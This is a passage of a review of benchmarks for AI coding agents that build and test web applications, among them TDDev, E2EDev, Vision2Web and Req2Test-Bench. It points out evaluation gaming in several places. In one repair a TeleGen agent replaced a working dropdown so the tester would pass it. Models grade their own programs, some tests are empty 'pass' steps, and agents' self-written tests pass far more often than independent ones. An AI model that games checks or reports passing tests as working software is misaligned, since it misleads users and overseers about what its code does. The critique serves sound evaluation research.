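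Such agreement rates can overstate how good a tester is. People judged about 70% of the tests on DeepSeek-V3's sites to be failures, so a tester that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. Agreement also depends on whether saved screenshots capture the behaviour being tested, and they may miss the behaviour that makes a web application hard to check. In *EvoWeb* (2026), people labelled 300 test runs. The tester's verdict matched theirs in 95.0% of the 261 runs that they could judge from screenshots, but in only 38.5% of the 39 that required them to inspect the live application.

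### What the repair loop gained

Wan and colleagues' main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, both from early 2026. They compared each schedule with a single run of the same coding agent, working from the request alone with no browser tests.

On WebGen-Bench, the best schedule in each set of runs scored 34 to 48 percentage points higher than the agent without TDDev. On ArtifactsBench, which consists largely of small games and animations, the best gain was only 7.6 points. Wan and colleagues think a capable model can often satisfy such requests on the first attempt.

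The best schedule differed from one set of runs to the next. These are the WebGen-Bench scores in percent. The first two rows come from a simple coding agent that the researchers built for the study, and the third from OpenCode, an open-source one:

| Model (as coder and tester) | Incremental | Whole-project | Agent-controlled | Without TDDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.5 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 31.3 |
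| Qwen3.5 | 71.4 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 with OpenCode | 45.7 | 50.7 | 27.3 | 11.7 |

Wan and colleagues attributed these figures to the models' coding styles. According to their logs, Sonnet tended to rewrite the whole application whenever it received a new feature, which overwrote earlier features and lost the benefit of the incremental schedule. Qwen3.5 tended to read the existing code and add to it. That suited the incremental schedule, but during long agent-controlled sessions it accumulated late patches that broke the server. The researchers concluded that developers should choose a schedule to suit the model.

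The evidence for that advice is thin. With OpenCode, Qwen3.5 did best on the whole-project schedule, so the best schedule doesn't depend on the model alone. The results also seem to come from only five applications, although the setup describes a sample of 50.

The scoring favoured the incremental and whole-project schedules, because each test kept its best verdict from up to five attempts, while the agent without TDDev had one attempt. If an agent's first attempt passes the login test but fails the search test, and its repair fixes search but breaks login, the project scores 100% on these two tests even though no version had both features working. This scoring hides regressions, which are one of the main risks in a repair loop. Sonnet's 65.8% doesn't have this problem, because the agent-controlled schedule also had only one scored attempt.

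### False alarms are not harmless

Wan and colleagues call their tester's false alarms "conservative but safe" because a false alarm only triggers an unnecessary repair round, whereas a missed fault lets a defect through. That is true only if an unnecessary repair does no damage and wastes little effort.

False failures can add up under the incremental schedule, because a feature counts as finished only when its own test and all the earlier ones pass together. If a tester wrongly failed a quarter of correct features at random, six tests on a faultless program would all pass only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases, the agent would receive a report of a fault that isn't there and start changing code that works. It might break something, and either way it would use up one of its five attempts. After the fifth, TDDev would move on from a feature that may have been correct all along.

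Even a correct fail verdict can lead to a poor repair if the report says too little about the cause. *TeleGen* provides evidence that more information helps even when the tester stays the same. Luo and colleagues added logging to a copy of each application, recorded what happened inside it during the browser tests, and had a model condense the logs for the repair agent. The logs could show, for instance, whether a click had reached the right code or whether the server had answered. (ARC lacked this kind of information when it failed to repair PrestaShop's "Recently Viewed" list.)

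One round of repair without logs raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 61.7% to 67.7%, and a round with condensed logs raised it to 76.2%. With the logs, 106 tests passed that had failed after repair without them, but 51 tests that had passed without them failed.

One of the successful repairs changed the code in response to a false alarm. In an application for recording customer calls, the user had to choose a client from an ordinary dropdown menu. The client list loaded correctly, but the browser tester couldn't operate the menu. The repair agent replaced the menu with clickable cards, which the tester could operate, so the test passed and the score went up. Luo and colleagues present this as a fault in the page that the logs helped to find. But the dropdown would presumably have worked for most people, and a long list of clients may be easier to use in a menu than as cards.

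Repair can also make programs worse before it makes them better. In the 2025 paper, TDDev scored 58.3% on WebGen-Bench's tests with no feedback, 25.3% after one repair round, 25.2% after two and 70.2% after three. The two middle scores can't be correct averages, because each is lower than the scores for all three types of test it combines. Those component scores imply averages nearer 50%, which would still be a drop, but a smaller one. The experiment was small, and the percentages fit a set of about 20 tests, so one test is worth around 5 points.

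In the same experiment, the share of TDDev's own generated tests that the programs passed rose from 19.6% with no feedback to 30.4% after two rounds, while their score on the reference tests fell. After the third round, the programs scored 70.2% on the reference tests but passed only 33.8% of the generated ones. The generated tests were evidently a poor guide to the reference score. Some may have checked for features the customer never asked for, since TDDev infers unstated requirements, and others may have wrongly reported failures. Wan and colleagues also found that results became more variable beyond five rounds, because the growing code made new errors more likely. They suggest running perhaps ten rounds and keeping the best version, which would require a reliable way to identify it.

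### The loop had already seen the tests

Wan and colleagues gave every schedule the same tests and also used those tests to calculate the final score. The gains of 34 to 48 points are therefore on tests the agent had been working to pass, and how the programs would do on unseen tests is unknown. For ARC, by contrast, people wrote the reference tests separately from the tests used for repair.

The paper leaves unclear whether people or TDDev wrote those tests. It counts six features per application, which fits WebGen-Bench's human tests better than the roughly twelve tests TDDev generates per application. If people wrote them, the experiment can't show what TDDev would achieve in its intended use, where a customer supplies one sentence and TDDev generates the tests. If TDDev wrote them, a wrong test could have distorted both the repairs and the score. The coverage figure of 57 out of 62 resolves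 neither problem, because it shows only that the generated tests address the right features.

TDDev's agents also have more information in this comparison. On the incremental schedule, the agent reads all the tests, including the expected results, before it begins, while the agent without TDDev reads only the request. An agent can more easily build a site where users can "filter policies" if it knows what the tester will click and what should then appear. Scores from the first attempts suggest that this advantage isn't the main explanation. On the whole-project schedule, the agent also starts from the tests, but before any repair its programs scored 21.3% with Sonnet, which is lower than without TDDev, and 29.0% with Qwen3.5, which is about 6 points higher than without it.

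In each set of runs, the same model wrote the code, tested it during repair and gave the final verdicts. Sonnet, for example, repeatedly changed its program until it accepted the result, and then graded it. If the model can't operate dropdown menus or overlooks a certain kind of fault, programs adapted to that weakness would score higher. The agent without TDDev had no chance to adapt its programs in this way. The same concern applies to *TeleGen*, whose repair agent received the tests and expected results before the same tester ran them again.

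Wan and colleagues could have reduced both problems by giving the loop half of each site's tests, keeping the other half for scoring, and having people or a different model judge a sample. WebGen-Bench has only about six tests per site, so each site's score would be rough, but the average over 101 sites would still be informative.

Three developers each built one application twice, first with TDDev and then with Bolt.diy, an open-source website builder, and refined each version until they were satisfied. This is the only evidence in which people decided whether a program was good enough. The developers spent 4.7 of 15.2 minutes on prompts, testing and corrections with Bolt.diy, while with TDDev they waited 18.7 minutes and did nothing after the initial request. All three liked being able to let TDDev run unattended, and one said the application worked from end to end. This supports the claim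 that TDDev saves developers' attention, but three developers are too few to show much about how often its programs are correct.

### Design images in the 2025 version

The 2026 experiments used only written requests. For the 2025 paper, an image model drew a design for each WebGen-Bench request, and Wan and colleagues gave TDDev both the request and the design. When TDDev started an application, it took a screenshot, compared it with the design and reported the differences to the coding agent along with the failed tests.

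The evaluation covered ten websites. A browser tester scored their functions, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated how closely each site resembled its design in layout, components, colours, proportions and overall look, on a scale from 1 (very poor match) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Tool | Accuracy with GPT-4.1 (%) | Similarity with GPT-4.1 | Accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Similarity with Claude Sonnet 4 |
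|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDDev | 78.2 | 2.3 | 70.2 | 4.3 |
| Cursor | 60.2 | 3.0 | 63.8 | 3.3 |
| Bolt.diy | 25.6 | 3.0 | 44.5 | 2.6 |

With GPT-4.1, TDDev had the best accuracy in the table but the lowest similarity. Judged by the functional tests alone, this version would have been the best choice, even though its site looked little like the picture. With Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was somewhat lower but the match was much closer. Feedback seems to have helped, as the similarity score rose from 2.3 without feedback to 4.3 after three rounds, despite a dip to 3.3 after the second.

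The high score deserves some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 both built and rated those sites. The pictures used as requirements also came from an image model, which had invented them from the written requests. They contained many details of layout and content that no customer had chosen, and a site could lose points for leaving those details out.

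## E2EDev and Vision2Web: judging programs built from text and from screenshots

TDDev's agents repaired their programs against the same tests that later decided their score. E2EDev and Vision2Web, two benchmarks from 2026, avoid this by hiding the tests from the coding agent. The agent builds a web application from the requirements, and the tests run only after it has finished.

That makes testing difficult, because someone has to prepare the tests before the code exists. E2EDev fixes the names of the buttons in advance so that ordinary scripts can find them. Vision2Web, whose agents work largely from pictures, uses a browser tester that looks at the page and a second model that scores how closely the page resembles the picture. The two methods are prone to different errors.

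### Requirements taken from finished programs

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) based *E2EDev* on programs that already worked. They searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for popular small web applications and kept 46, including calculators, forms and simple games. A person had to be able to try each one out in about five minutes, without setting up a database first.

One language model agent then read the source code and described what the code did, another turned the description into requirements, and a third wrote test scenarios in Given/When/Then form. People tried the features in the original programs and corrected about 20% of the requirements. They also corrected nearly half of the scenarios, mostly because the wording was too vague to turn into a script.

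A fourth agent wrote a Python script for each scenario and ran it on the original program. If the script failed, the agent changed it and tried again, up to six times. About one script in five still failed after the last attempt, and a person had to finish it. The finished set has 244 requirements and 703 tests, or roughly five requirements and 15 tests per program. The tests count as reference tests because people checked them, although models wrote most of the first drafts.

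Preparing one program took 3.5 hours on average and cost about half a dollar in model use. In an earlier attempt, five people without a testing background wrote everything by chatting with a model. About a fifth of their tests didn't run, and they agreed very little on what to test.

All the finished tests pass on the original programs, which helps guard against false alarms. But the agent revised the tests until the programs passed, and it may have done this by making some tests check less. Running the tests on mutants of the 46 programs would show how often that happened.

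At least one test, printed as an example by Liu and colleagues, skips a check that its scenario describes. The requirement, for a virtual piano, states that clicking a key must play the matching sound and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The scenario includes a step for the sound, but the code for that step is just the Python word `pass`, which does nothing. A silent piano would pass this test, though anyone who read only the scenario would think the test checked the sound. The step may have been left empty because sound is hard to check in a browser.

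Another weakness of working backwards is that the requirements describe what the original program does, so the new program has to reproduce any fault the reviewers overlooked.

### How a script finds a button in unseen code

E2EDev's scripts find buttons by an invisible label, the `data-testid` attribute, which a programmer can attach to any element of a web page. GPT-4o labelled the buttons and fields of the original programs before the other agents began, and the requirements mention the labels. For example, the piano's A key is labelled `piano-key-a`. A coding agent can give the key any size or colour and organize the code in any way, provided the key has the right label.

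The labels are an interface, like the name `shipping_cost` in the shop example. They let a script test a program that nobody had seen when the script was written months earlier, without a model to interpret the page. The script will also nearly always return the same verdict on the same program.

The labels make the tasks less realistic, because few customers would write them into a request and a list of them tells the agent which controls the page needs. They can also cause a working program to fail. The general description of the piano spells the attribute `data-test-id`, while the detailed requirement spells it `data-testid`. The printed script looks only for the second spelling, so an agent that followed the general description could build a working piano and still fail.

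The same script has a timing problem. It clicks the key, checks that the highlight is there, waits 150 milliseconds and checks that the highlight has gone. On a slow computer, a correct highlight could disappear before the first check.

### Scores per requirement and per project

Liu and colleagues count a requirement as met only if all its tests pass. For each project they calculate the share of requirements met and the share of tests passed, then average over the 46 projects. The table gives both averages, in percent, for two of the six models they tried.

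| Tool | Requirements met, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tests passed, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Requirements met, GPT-4o | Tests passed, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 53.8 | 69.4 | 50.8 | 66.6 |
| MapCoder | 49.6 | 65.7 | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-Collaboration | 49.0 | 61.5 | 46.8 | 61.2 |
| Model alone | 48.7 | 63.1 | 46.0 | 60.9 |
| ChatDev | 44.7 | 58.1 | 42.7 | 58.9 |
| SWE-agent | 44.7 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 58.1 |
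| OpenHands | 43.5 | 57.8 | 39.3 | 55.3 |
| MetaGPT | 5.4 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The best tool, GPT-Engineer, has one model work through the requirements and write the whole project, and it scored about 5 points higher than the model alone. Self-Collaboration, MapCoder, ChatDev and MetaGPT divide the work among several agents with different roles. They scored at most 2 points higher than the model alone, and sometimes lower. ChatDev with GPT-4o also cost about twelve times as much per project as the model alone. OpenHands and SWE-agent were outside their usual setting, since people normally guide OpenHands as it works and SWE-agent normally repairs existing code.

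Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are both weak by late-2026 standards. Newer models would probably score much higher, so the table is more useful for comparing tools and measures than for judging what agents can do now.

Neither measure gives the share of projects that met every requirement. For GPT-Engineer with Claude Haiku, that share can't be above 54%, because each perfect project adds its full weight to the average. If requirements failed independently, a project with five requirements would meet them all about 5% of the time (0.54⁵ ≈ 0.046). Failures tend to cluster in the harder projects, so the real share is probably higher, but it could still be low.

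MetaGPT did much worse here than in the ARC experiments, where it ran on a newer model. Liu and colleagues examined its failures by hand and attributed 44% to inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors. But MetaGPT also has a product manager agent, which repeatedly rewrote or shortened the requirements. On a separate set of small programming exercises, nearly 30% of MetaGPT's answers with GPT-4o had the wrong function name and failed even where the logic was right. If a `data-testid` label got lost in the same way, a scripted test would fail on a working button.

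### Why requirements go unmet

In most of the other tools' failures on E2EDev, the feature largely worked but a detail was wrong. Testers tried a sample of the programs and sorted the unmet requirements by cause. They found 166 unmet requirements in the programs that GPT-4o-mini built without MetaGPT, of which 110 were errors of detail and only 4 were missing altogether.

For example, ChatDev lost one such detail when building a calculator. If the user pressed several operators in a row, such as + and then ×, the display was supposed to keep only the last. Self-Collaboration's plan included this case, and its program handled it. ChatDev's plan was only for the function to add the operator to the display, and its program failed the test. In ChatDev, the agent that writes the code gets general guidance from another agent and doesn't see the detailed requirements.

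Agents seem to leave out more when the documents are longer. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked agents to rebuild 50 Python packages from written requirements. Their benchmark is called E2EDevBench and is different from E2EDev. The original packages averaged about 2,000 lines of code, and each document had around 50 requirements. The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 53.5% of the requirements.

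Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,000 unmet requirements and traced each to its origin. A model proposed the cause and people corrected it.

| Cause | Share of unmet requirements (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9 |
| The agent misunderstood or oversimplified it | 22.2 |
| Another feature that it depended on was broken | 21.0 |
| The agent built only the common case | 12.5 |
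| The agent's own tests were too weak to reveal the fault | 5.7 |
| An early design decision made it impossible | 5.6 |
| The task was technically too hard | 3.2 |
| The agent forgot information or plans along the way | 1.9 |

Half of the failures came from overlooking or misunderstanding the document, and only 3% from technical difficulty. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents need to improve at understanding and planning more than at writing code. That seems right, although the categories can overlap. A feature that handles only the common case may also come from a misreading, and better tests would have revealed many of the omissions, whatever caused them.

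The agents' own tests revealed little about whether the programs worked. On average, the finished programs passed 93% of them. The researchers had a separate agent adapt the original packages' tests to each new program, without letting it change the program, and the pass rate on those tests was 60%. The agents' own tests ran slightly more lines of code than the adapted ones (156 against 142), so lower coverage doesn't explain their higher pass rate. Some failures on the adapted tests may have occurred because the second agent adapted them badly. But the first agents had instructions to keep debugging until their own tests passed, so the 93% mainly shows that they followed those instructions.

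The system met fewer requirements when a designer agent wrote a detailed plan before the developer agent began. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this version met 32.8% of the requirements, compared with 53.5% for a developer followed by a tester. The planning version also did worse with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer could still read the original document, but Zeng and colleagues think it treated the plan as authoritative and copied the plan's mistakes. Together with the ChatDev and MetaGPT results, this suggests that requirements are often lost when the customer's document is summarized before the code is written.

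Results also varied by chance. Over three runs of the developer–tester version, the agents met 796 requirements every time and another 526 only once.

### What a screenshot settles

A screenshot can fill some of the gaps in a written document, because it shows a site's margins, colours and menus more exactly than pages of text could. But it shows the site at only one moment, on one size of screen, with one set of data.

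*Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is built from real websites. One of its tasks is a forum where people who rent out their homes exchange advice. The agent receives pictures of the pages and a requirement document. On the page for writing a new post, a member enters a title, chooses a topic and sub-topic, writes the content and presses "Submit".

Suppose two agents both reproduce this page perfectly. If a member presses "Submit" without writing any content, the first site shows an error message and the second publishes an empty post. Both pages look the same until someone presses the button, so the picture can't show which is right. The document marks the content as required, so the first site is right. The table covers several such questions, using the shortened document that He and colleagues print.

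| Question about the page | The picture | The written requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the fields and buttons, and what are their labels? | Settled | Lists the fields but not their positions |
| Who may open the page? | Open | Only members who have logged in |
| What happens if the content is empty? | Open | Content is required, but the error message is open |
| What happens after a successful "Submit"? | Open | The member can view the new post |
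| Does "Cancel" delete a half-written post without asking? | Open | Open |
| How does the page look on a phone? | Open | Open |

The agent has to guess at anything that neither source specifies. Another picture, such as one of the error message or of the page on a phone, could supply some of these details. But it wouldn't show what makes the error appear or how the page should look at screen widths between those pictured.

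You also can't tell from a screenshot which text is fixed and which is data. If a screenshot of a member's profile shows "12 posts", an agent could type 12 into the page and match the screenshot exactly. The fault would appear only when the member wrote a thirteenth post. The screenshot is ambiguous in the same way as the shop's "over 50 euros".

### Three levels, with a script for the tester

Vision2Web has 193 tasks at three levels. For the 100 static pages, the agent gets pictures of the page on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, and has to reproduce only its appearance. For each of the 66 interactive sites, which have several pages, the agent gets about six pictures and a short text on how the pages connect. The 27 full applications also need a server and stored data, and come with a longer requirement document and an average of 28 tests each.

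The browser tester is GLM-4.6V, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that works from screenshots. Vision2Web reports that such testers behave erratically when their instructions are as loose as "test the login function", so it gives the tester a workflow, which is a sequence of steps, each with an objective, a list of actions and the results to check. Experts drafted the workflows, Claude Code added detail and suggested missing cases, and people reviewed the expanded workflows.

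The workflow for the forum's new-post page goes roughly like this:

1. Log in with a given phone number and press "Post" in the navigation bar. The second model then compares the page with the picture.
2. Enter a title, choose the topic "Homes" and select a sub-topic. Check that the page shows all three choices.
3. Press "Submit" with the content still empty. Check that the site refuses the post and displays an error message.
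4. Add the content and press "Submit" again. Check that the new post appears with the right title and content.

The third step distinguishes the two forum sites. The fixed actions also stop the tester from visiting other parts of the site or working around a fault, for instance by typing a page's address when the button that should lead there is broken.

These instructions work on unseen code because the pictures and the document given to the coding agent specify the text on the buttons. The tester can find a button by its visible text, such as "Post", whereas E2EDev uses a `data-testid` label. This is closer to how people specify websites, but it depends on the tester recognizing the button on the screen.

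All the steps in a workflow share one browser session, so a broken login could make every later step fail. To limit this, the experts put different parts of a site, such as a shop's product pages, basket and checkout, into separate workflows.

He et al. tested eight models, each with two coding agents. The table shows results for the four strongest models with OpenHands. Function is the percentage of functional steps that passed. Appearance is the score, from 0 to 100, that the second model gave for likeness to the pictures.

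| Model | Static page: appearance | Interactive site: appearance | Interactive site: function | Full application: appearance | Full application: function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 38.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 61.4 | 18.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 59.0 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 11.7 | 22.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro was best at copying a single page and worst of the four at building a full application. GPT-5's interactive sites worked nearly as well as those of Claude Opus 4.5 but looked much less like the screenshots. A benchmark should therefore test both appearance and function, because appearance is a poor guide to which model builds working sites, and a site that works can still look very different from what the customer asked for.

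The low appearance scores for full applications probably reflect broken functions as well as poor copying. In the forum workflow, the tester has to log in and press "Post" before the page is compared with its picture. If the login fails, the comparison presumably uses whatever page is on the screen. Some applications never started, including about a fifth of Gemini 3 Pro's.

In the functional tests for full applications, Claude Opus did best on page navigation (66% passed) and login (62%). It passed 43% of the tests on tracking the application's state and 33% of those on handling files and media, both of which a screenshot shows little about. He and colleagues also observed that agents tended to build the common path and leave out boundary cases and specific constraints, as Zeng and colleagues had found with text alone.

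These models are about a year old, and scores have risen since. In a later check with the same tester, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.6 for function on full applications, about twice Sonnet 4.5's score. Newer leaderboard scores may not be directly comparable because, according to the *Vision2Web* project page, each submission is scored with the current season's tester and visual judge, which the researchers plan to update every quarter.

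### Pixels and visual judgement

The simplest way to measure likeness is to compare two images pixel by pixel. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, a "Submit" button of 120 by 40 pixels takes up 0.23% of the area. A page without the button could match the picture on more than 99.7% of its pixels, even though nobody could post anything. But if the banner at the top is 10 pixels too tall, everything below it moves down and much of the text no longer lines up. The pixel score could fall a long way over a difference most people wouldn't notice.

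He and colleagues rejected pixel comparison because it often departs from human judgement in this way. Their visual judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the picture and a screenshot of the finished page. It divides the page into blocks, such as the menu, a form and the footer, and gives each block one of five scores:

- 1 if it can see no difference
- 0.75 for slight flaws, such as a misalignment of less than 2 pixels
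- 0.5 for a noticeable mismatch
- 0.25 if the block is recognizable but badly wrong
- 0 if the block is missing or entirely wrong

The page's score is the average of its blocks' scores. If the menu scores 1, the form 0.75 and the footer 0, the page gets 58%.

This scores the tall banner more sensibly, at least if the model judges each block by its own layout and doesn't apply the 2-pixel rule too literally. But every block counts the same, so a missing footer lowers the score as much as a missing form. A missing "Submit" button might lower one block's score by only a quarter or half. The model could also miss a price of 77 euros where the picture has 72, whereas a pixel comparison would register the changed digit even if it barely affected the total score.

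How often a model overlooks such things depends on its visual perception, which is still weaker than its reasoning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

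*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar gaps in basic visual skills. Eight models all failed on 16% of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. The difficult items included tasks that required locating things in an image, reading text and understanding space. GPT-6 Astra, added to the comparison later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 skills but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour.

Neither benchmark asked models to compare web pages, so the error rates don't directly apply to that task. But a visual judge has to locate blocks, read labels and compare colours, and a model that can't do these things reliably will give unreliable scores.

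The coding agents have the same trouble. He and colleagues found misaligned layouts and wrong colours even on static pages. When a task supplied photographs and icons, the agents relied too much on the file names and often made visible mistakes if the names were unhelpful. A judge with the same weaknesses would overlook these errors. Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the risk, because some images are misread by every model.

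TDDev's tester avoids most of these problems by reading a text outline of the page instead of looking at it, but this means it could pass a form whose text is white on a white background.

### How far the judges agree with people

All three studies compared their automatic verdicts with those of people.

| Automatic judge | Measure | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2EDev's scripts | Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.86 |
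| Zeng and colleagues' model judge | Share of equal verdicts | 76–84% | 78–88% |
| Vision2Web's browser tester | Share of equal verdicts | 87.2% | not given |
| Vision2Web's visual judge | Rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The rows use different measures, so they don't show which judge is best. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the judge and a person put the pages in the same order, and 0 if their orders are unrelated. In every row that has both figures, the judge agreed with people somewhat less than people agreed with one another.

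Zeng and colleagues' judge has an easier task than a browser tester in one respect, because it reads the code and the results of the adapted tests, then marks each requirement as met or unmet. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as met only if it is marked as met every time. That should reduce random errors, but it won't help if the model misreads a requirement the same way each time.

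Vision2Web's visual judge had an average rank correlation of 0.66 over 100 pictures but a median of 0.80, so it did well on most pictures and badly on a minority. Rank correlation measures only whether better pages score higher than worse ones, not whether a score of 50 is deserved. Four visual judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the same four coding models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

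Gemini 3 Pro judged its own pages in the main results and gave them the highest average for static pages. In the later check, though, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the four judges, and it ranked its own sites last, as the other three did. That is some evidence against strong favouritism, but it doesn't settle a lead of 2.4 points. (Zhipu AI, where some of the researchers worked, made the browser tester but none of the coding models in the main comparison.)

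He and colleagues also replaced the browser tester with GPT-5 mini and got almost the same overall function score, 31.7 instead of 31.4. Two testers can disagree about individual features and still reach the same average, because a tester's false alarms can offset its missed faults. Such disagreements may not matter much for a benchmark that ranks models over hundreds of tests.

The browser tester was wrong on 32 of the 250 steps that people rechecked. Such errors matter more to someone with a single website. At that rate, a full application with 28 tests would get three or four wrong verdicts. The owner could find the false alarms by trying each feature that failed, but finding the missed faults would mean trying every feature that passed too. He et al. report only the total number of errors, so it isn't clear which kind is more common.

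## Req2Test-Bench: whether agents can write adequate tests from requirements

E2EDev and Vision2Web come with tests that people wrote or checked. An agent building a new program from a customer's document usually has to write the tests as well. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, measured how often such tests check enough. In their benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, an agent writes the test for a requirement without seeing the code that meets it, much as ARC's agents do. (Yun Lin worked on both projects.)

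### A requirement without its code

The requirements come from projects that practise behaviour-driven development. Each requirement is a scenario written in Given/When/Then sentences, with a short description of its feature. For each sentence, such as "then shipping is free", a programmer writes a *step definition*, the code that the test tool runs when it reaches that sentence. The agent must write all the step definitions for a scenario, plus any helper code they need. The developers' own code for a scenario spans about five files on average.

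The agent also gets the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that the developers' test calls directly in its When and Then steps. It doesn't see which values the developers pass to these functions or what the test compares.

Qi and colleagues prepared two versions of the rest of the project. In one, they replaced the code behind the required behaviour with placeholders that stop with an error. In the other, they replaced all of the program code this way. Both versions keep the shared test data and set-up files but leave out the step definitions of every scenario, so the agent can't copy from other tests. The agent can run commands and try parts of its own test, but it can't observe the required behaviour, so it has no output to copy into an assertion.

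### Recovering the developers' tests

Qi and colleagues chose eight open-source projects in five programming languages. Three are online shop systems, including PrestaShop, which ARC had to copy. The others are a library for Word documents (python-docx), a toolkit for the Algorand blockchain, a service for managing internet-connected devices (Kapua), a petitions site and a piece of agent software.

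Req2Test-Bench kept a scenario only if it passed on its own in three runs. It then recovered the code behind each scenario by recording which step definition the test tool ran for each sentence and following the calls from there to the helper code. To confirm that this was the right code, it checked that the scenario passed with only the recovered code and the project's shared test files in place. It also removed the recovered code and checked that the tool still started but the scenario did not pass. Both results had to hold three times.

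This produced 5,086 pairs, each with a requirement and a test written by developers. Many of the tests are near-duplicates that share the same step definitions, so the agents worked on one from each group of near-duplicates, 2,051 in all.

Qi and colleagues excluded scenarios that need a browser. Nearly half of the 5,086 tests run the assembled program, but through a command line or similar entry point. None of the tests operates a website as TDDev's browser tester does, so the results may not apply to end-to-end tests of web pages.

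### Passing and being kill-complete

The simpler of the two main measures is the share of requirements for which the agent's test passes on the real, complete program. A test that fails there would raise a false alarm. But a test can also pass without checking anything. Here is a step definition for the shop, in Python:

```
@then("shipping is free")
def check_shipping(context):
    pass
```

This step is empty, like the sound check in E2EDev's piano test. Test tools generally count a step as successful unless its code reports an error. Behat, which three of the eight projects use, documents this rule. If all the step definitions are empty, the scenario passes on any program, even one without a checkout.

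The second measure therefore uses mutants, which Qi and colleagues made by, for example, replacing a returned value or removing a call. For each requirement, they ran the developers' test on the mutants whose changed lines it executes and recorded which ones it killed, about 121 on average. A generated test is *kill-complete* if it passes on the real program and kills every mutant that the developers' test kills. If D is the set of mutants the developers' test kills and G the set the generated test kills, the share of kills reproduced is

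|G ∩ D| / |D|

and a kill-complete test has a share of 1.

Suppose the shop's developers test a 60-euro basket by checking the shipping charge and the order total. Mutant A never gives free shipping. Mutant B shows free shipping but still adds 5 euros to the total. Mutant C gives free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, instead of only on orders above 50.

| Test | Real program | Mutant A | Mutant B | Mutant C | Kills reproduced |
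|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: shipping and total | pass | killed | killed | missed | reference |
| Generated test: shipping and total | pass | killed | killed | missed | 100% (kill-complete) |
| Generated test: shipping only | pass | killed | missed | missed | 50% |
| Generated test: empty steps | pass | missed | missed | missed | 0% |

A generated test can be kill-complete without killing mutant C, because the developers' test misses it too. Kill-complete tests can still miss many faults, since the developers' tests in the benchmark kill only 28% of the mutants whose lines they run.

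### Results by agent, model and cost

Qi and colleagues tried the coding agents OpenHands, Claude Code, the open-source Aider and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each had one scored attempt per requirement. The table gives averages over the eight projects, in percent, and the cost per attempt when only the required behaviour's code is hidden. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem at length before answering.

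| Agent and model | Reasoning | Passes | Kill-complete | Passes, all code hidden | Kill-complete, all code hidden | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 9.7 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 32.7 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 16.6 | 0.19 |
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | off | 57.6 | 23.6 | 47.4 | 21.3 | 0.12 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Luna | high | 66.2 | 28.3 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 0.04 |
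| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol | high | 73.5 | 31.3 | 65.3 | 29.1 | 1.16 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | high | 80.5 | 34.4 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 0.16 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | 80.9 | 35.9 | 78.4 | 34.8 | 0.68 |
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | high | 82.8 | 33.8 | 75.4 | 33.7 | 0.24 |

Codex with DeepSeek and high reasoning passes most often, but only about two in five of its passing tests are kill-complete. Claude Code with Sonnet has slightly more kill-complete tests. The 95% confidence interval for Codex with DeepSeek runs from 28.4% to 38.1%, so the last three rows are too close to rank on that measure.

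Turning on reasoning for Codex with DeepSeek added 25 points to its pass rate and 10 to its share of kill-complete tests, for about twice the cost. Moving from the smaller GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Sol helped much less, adding 3 points to the share of kill-complete tests for 30 times the cost per attempt. DeepSeek did at least as well as Sol at a fifth of the price.

Hiding all the code lowered the pass rates of the five high-reasoning configurations by 2.5 to 9.1 points, but lowered their rates of kill-complete tests by at most 3.7 points. Reading the surrounding code seems mainly to help an agent write a test that runs. This is fairly encouraging for using agents to write tests before any code exists, although the agents in this experiment still had the interfaces and the shared test data.

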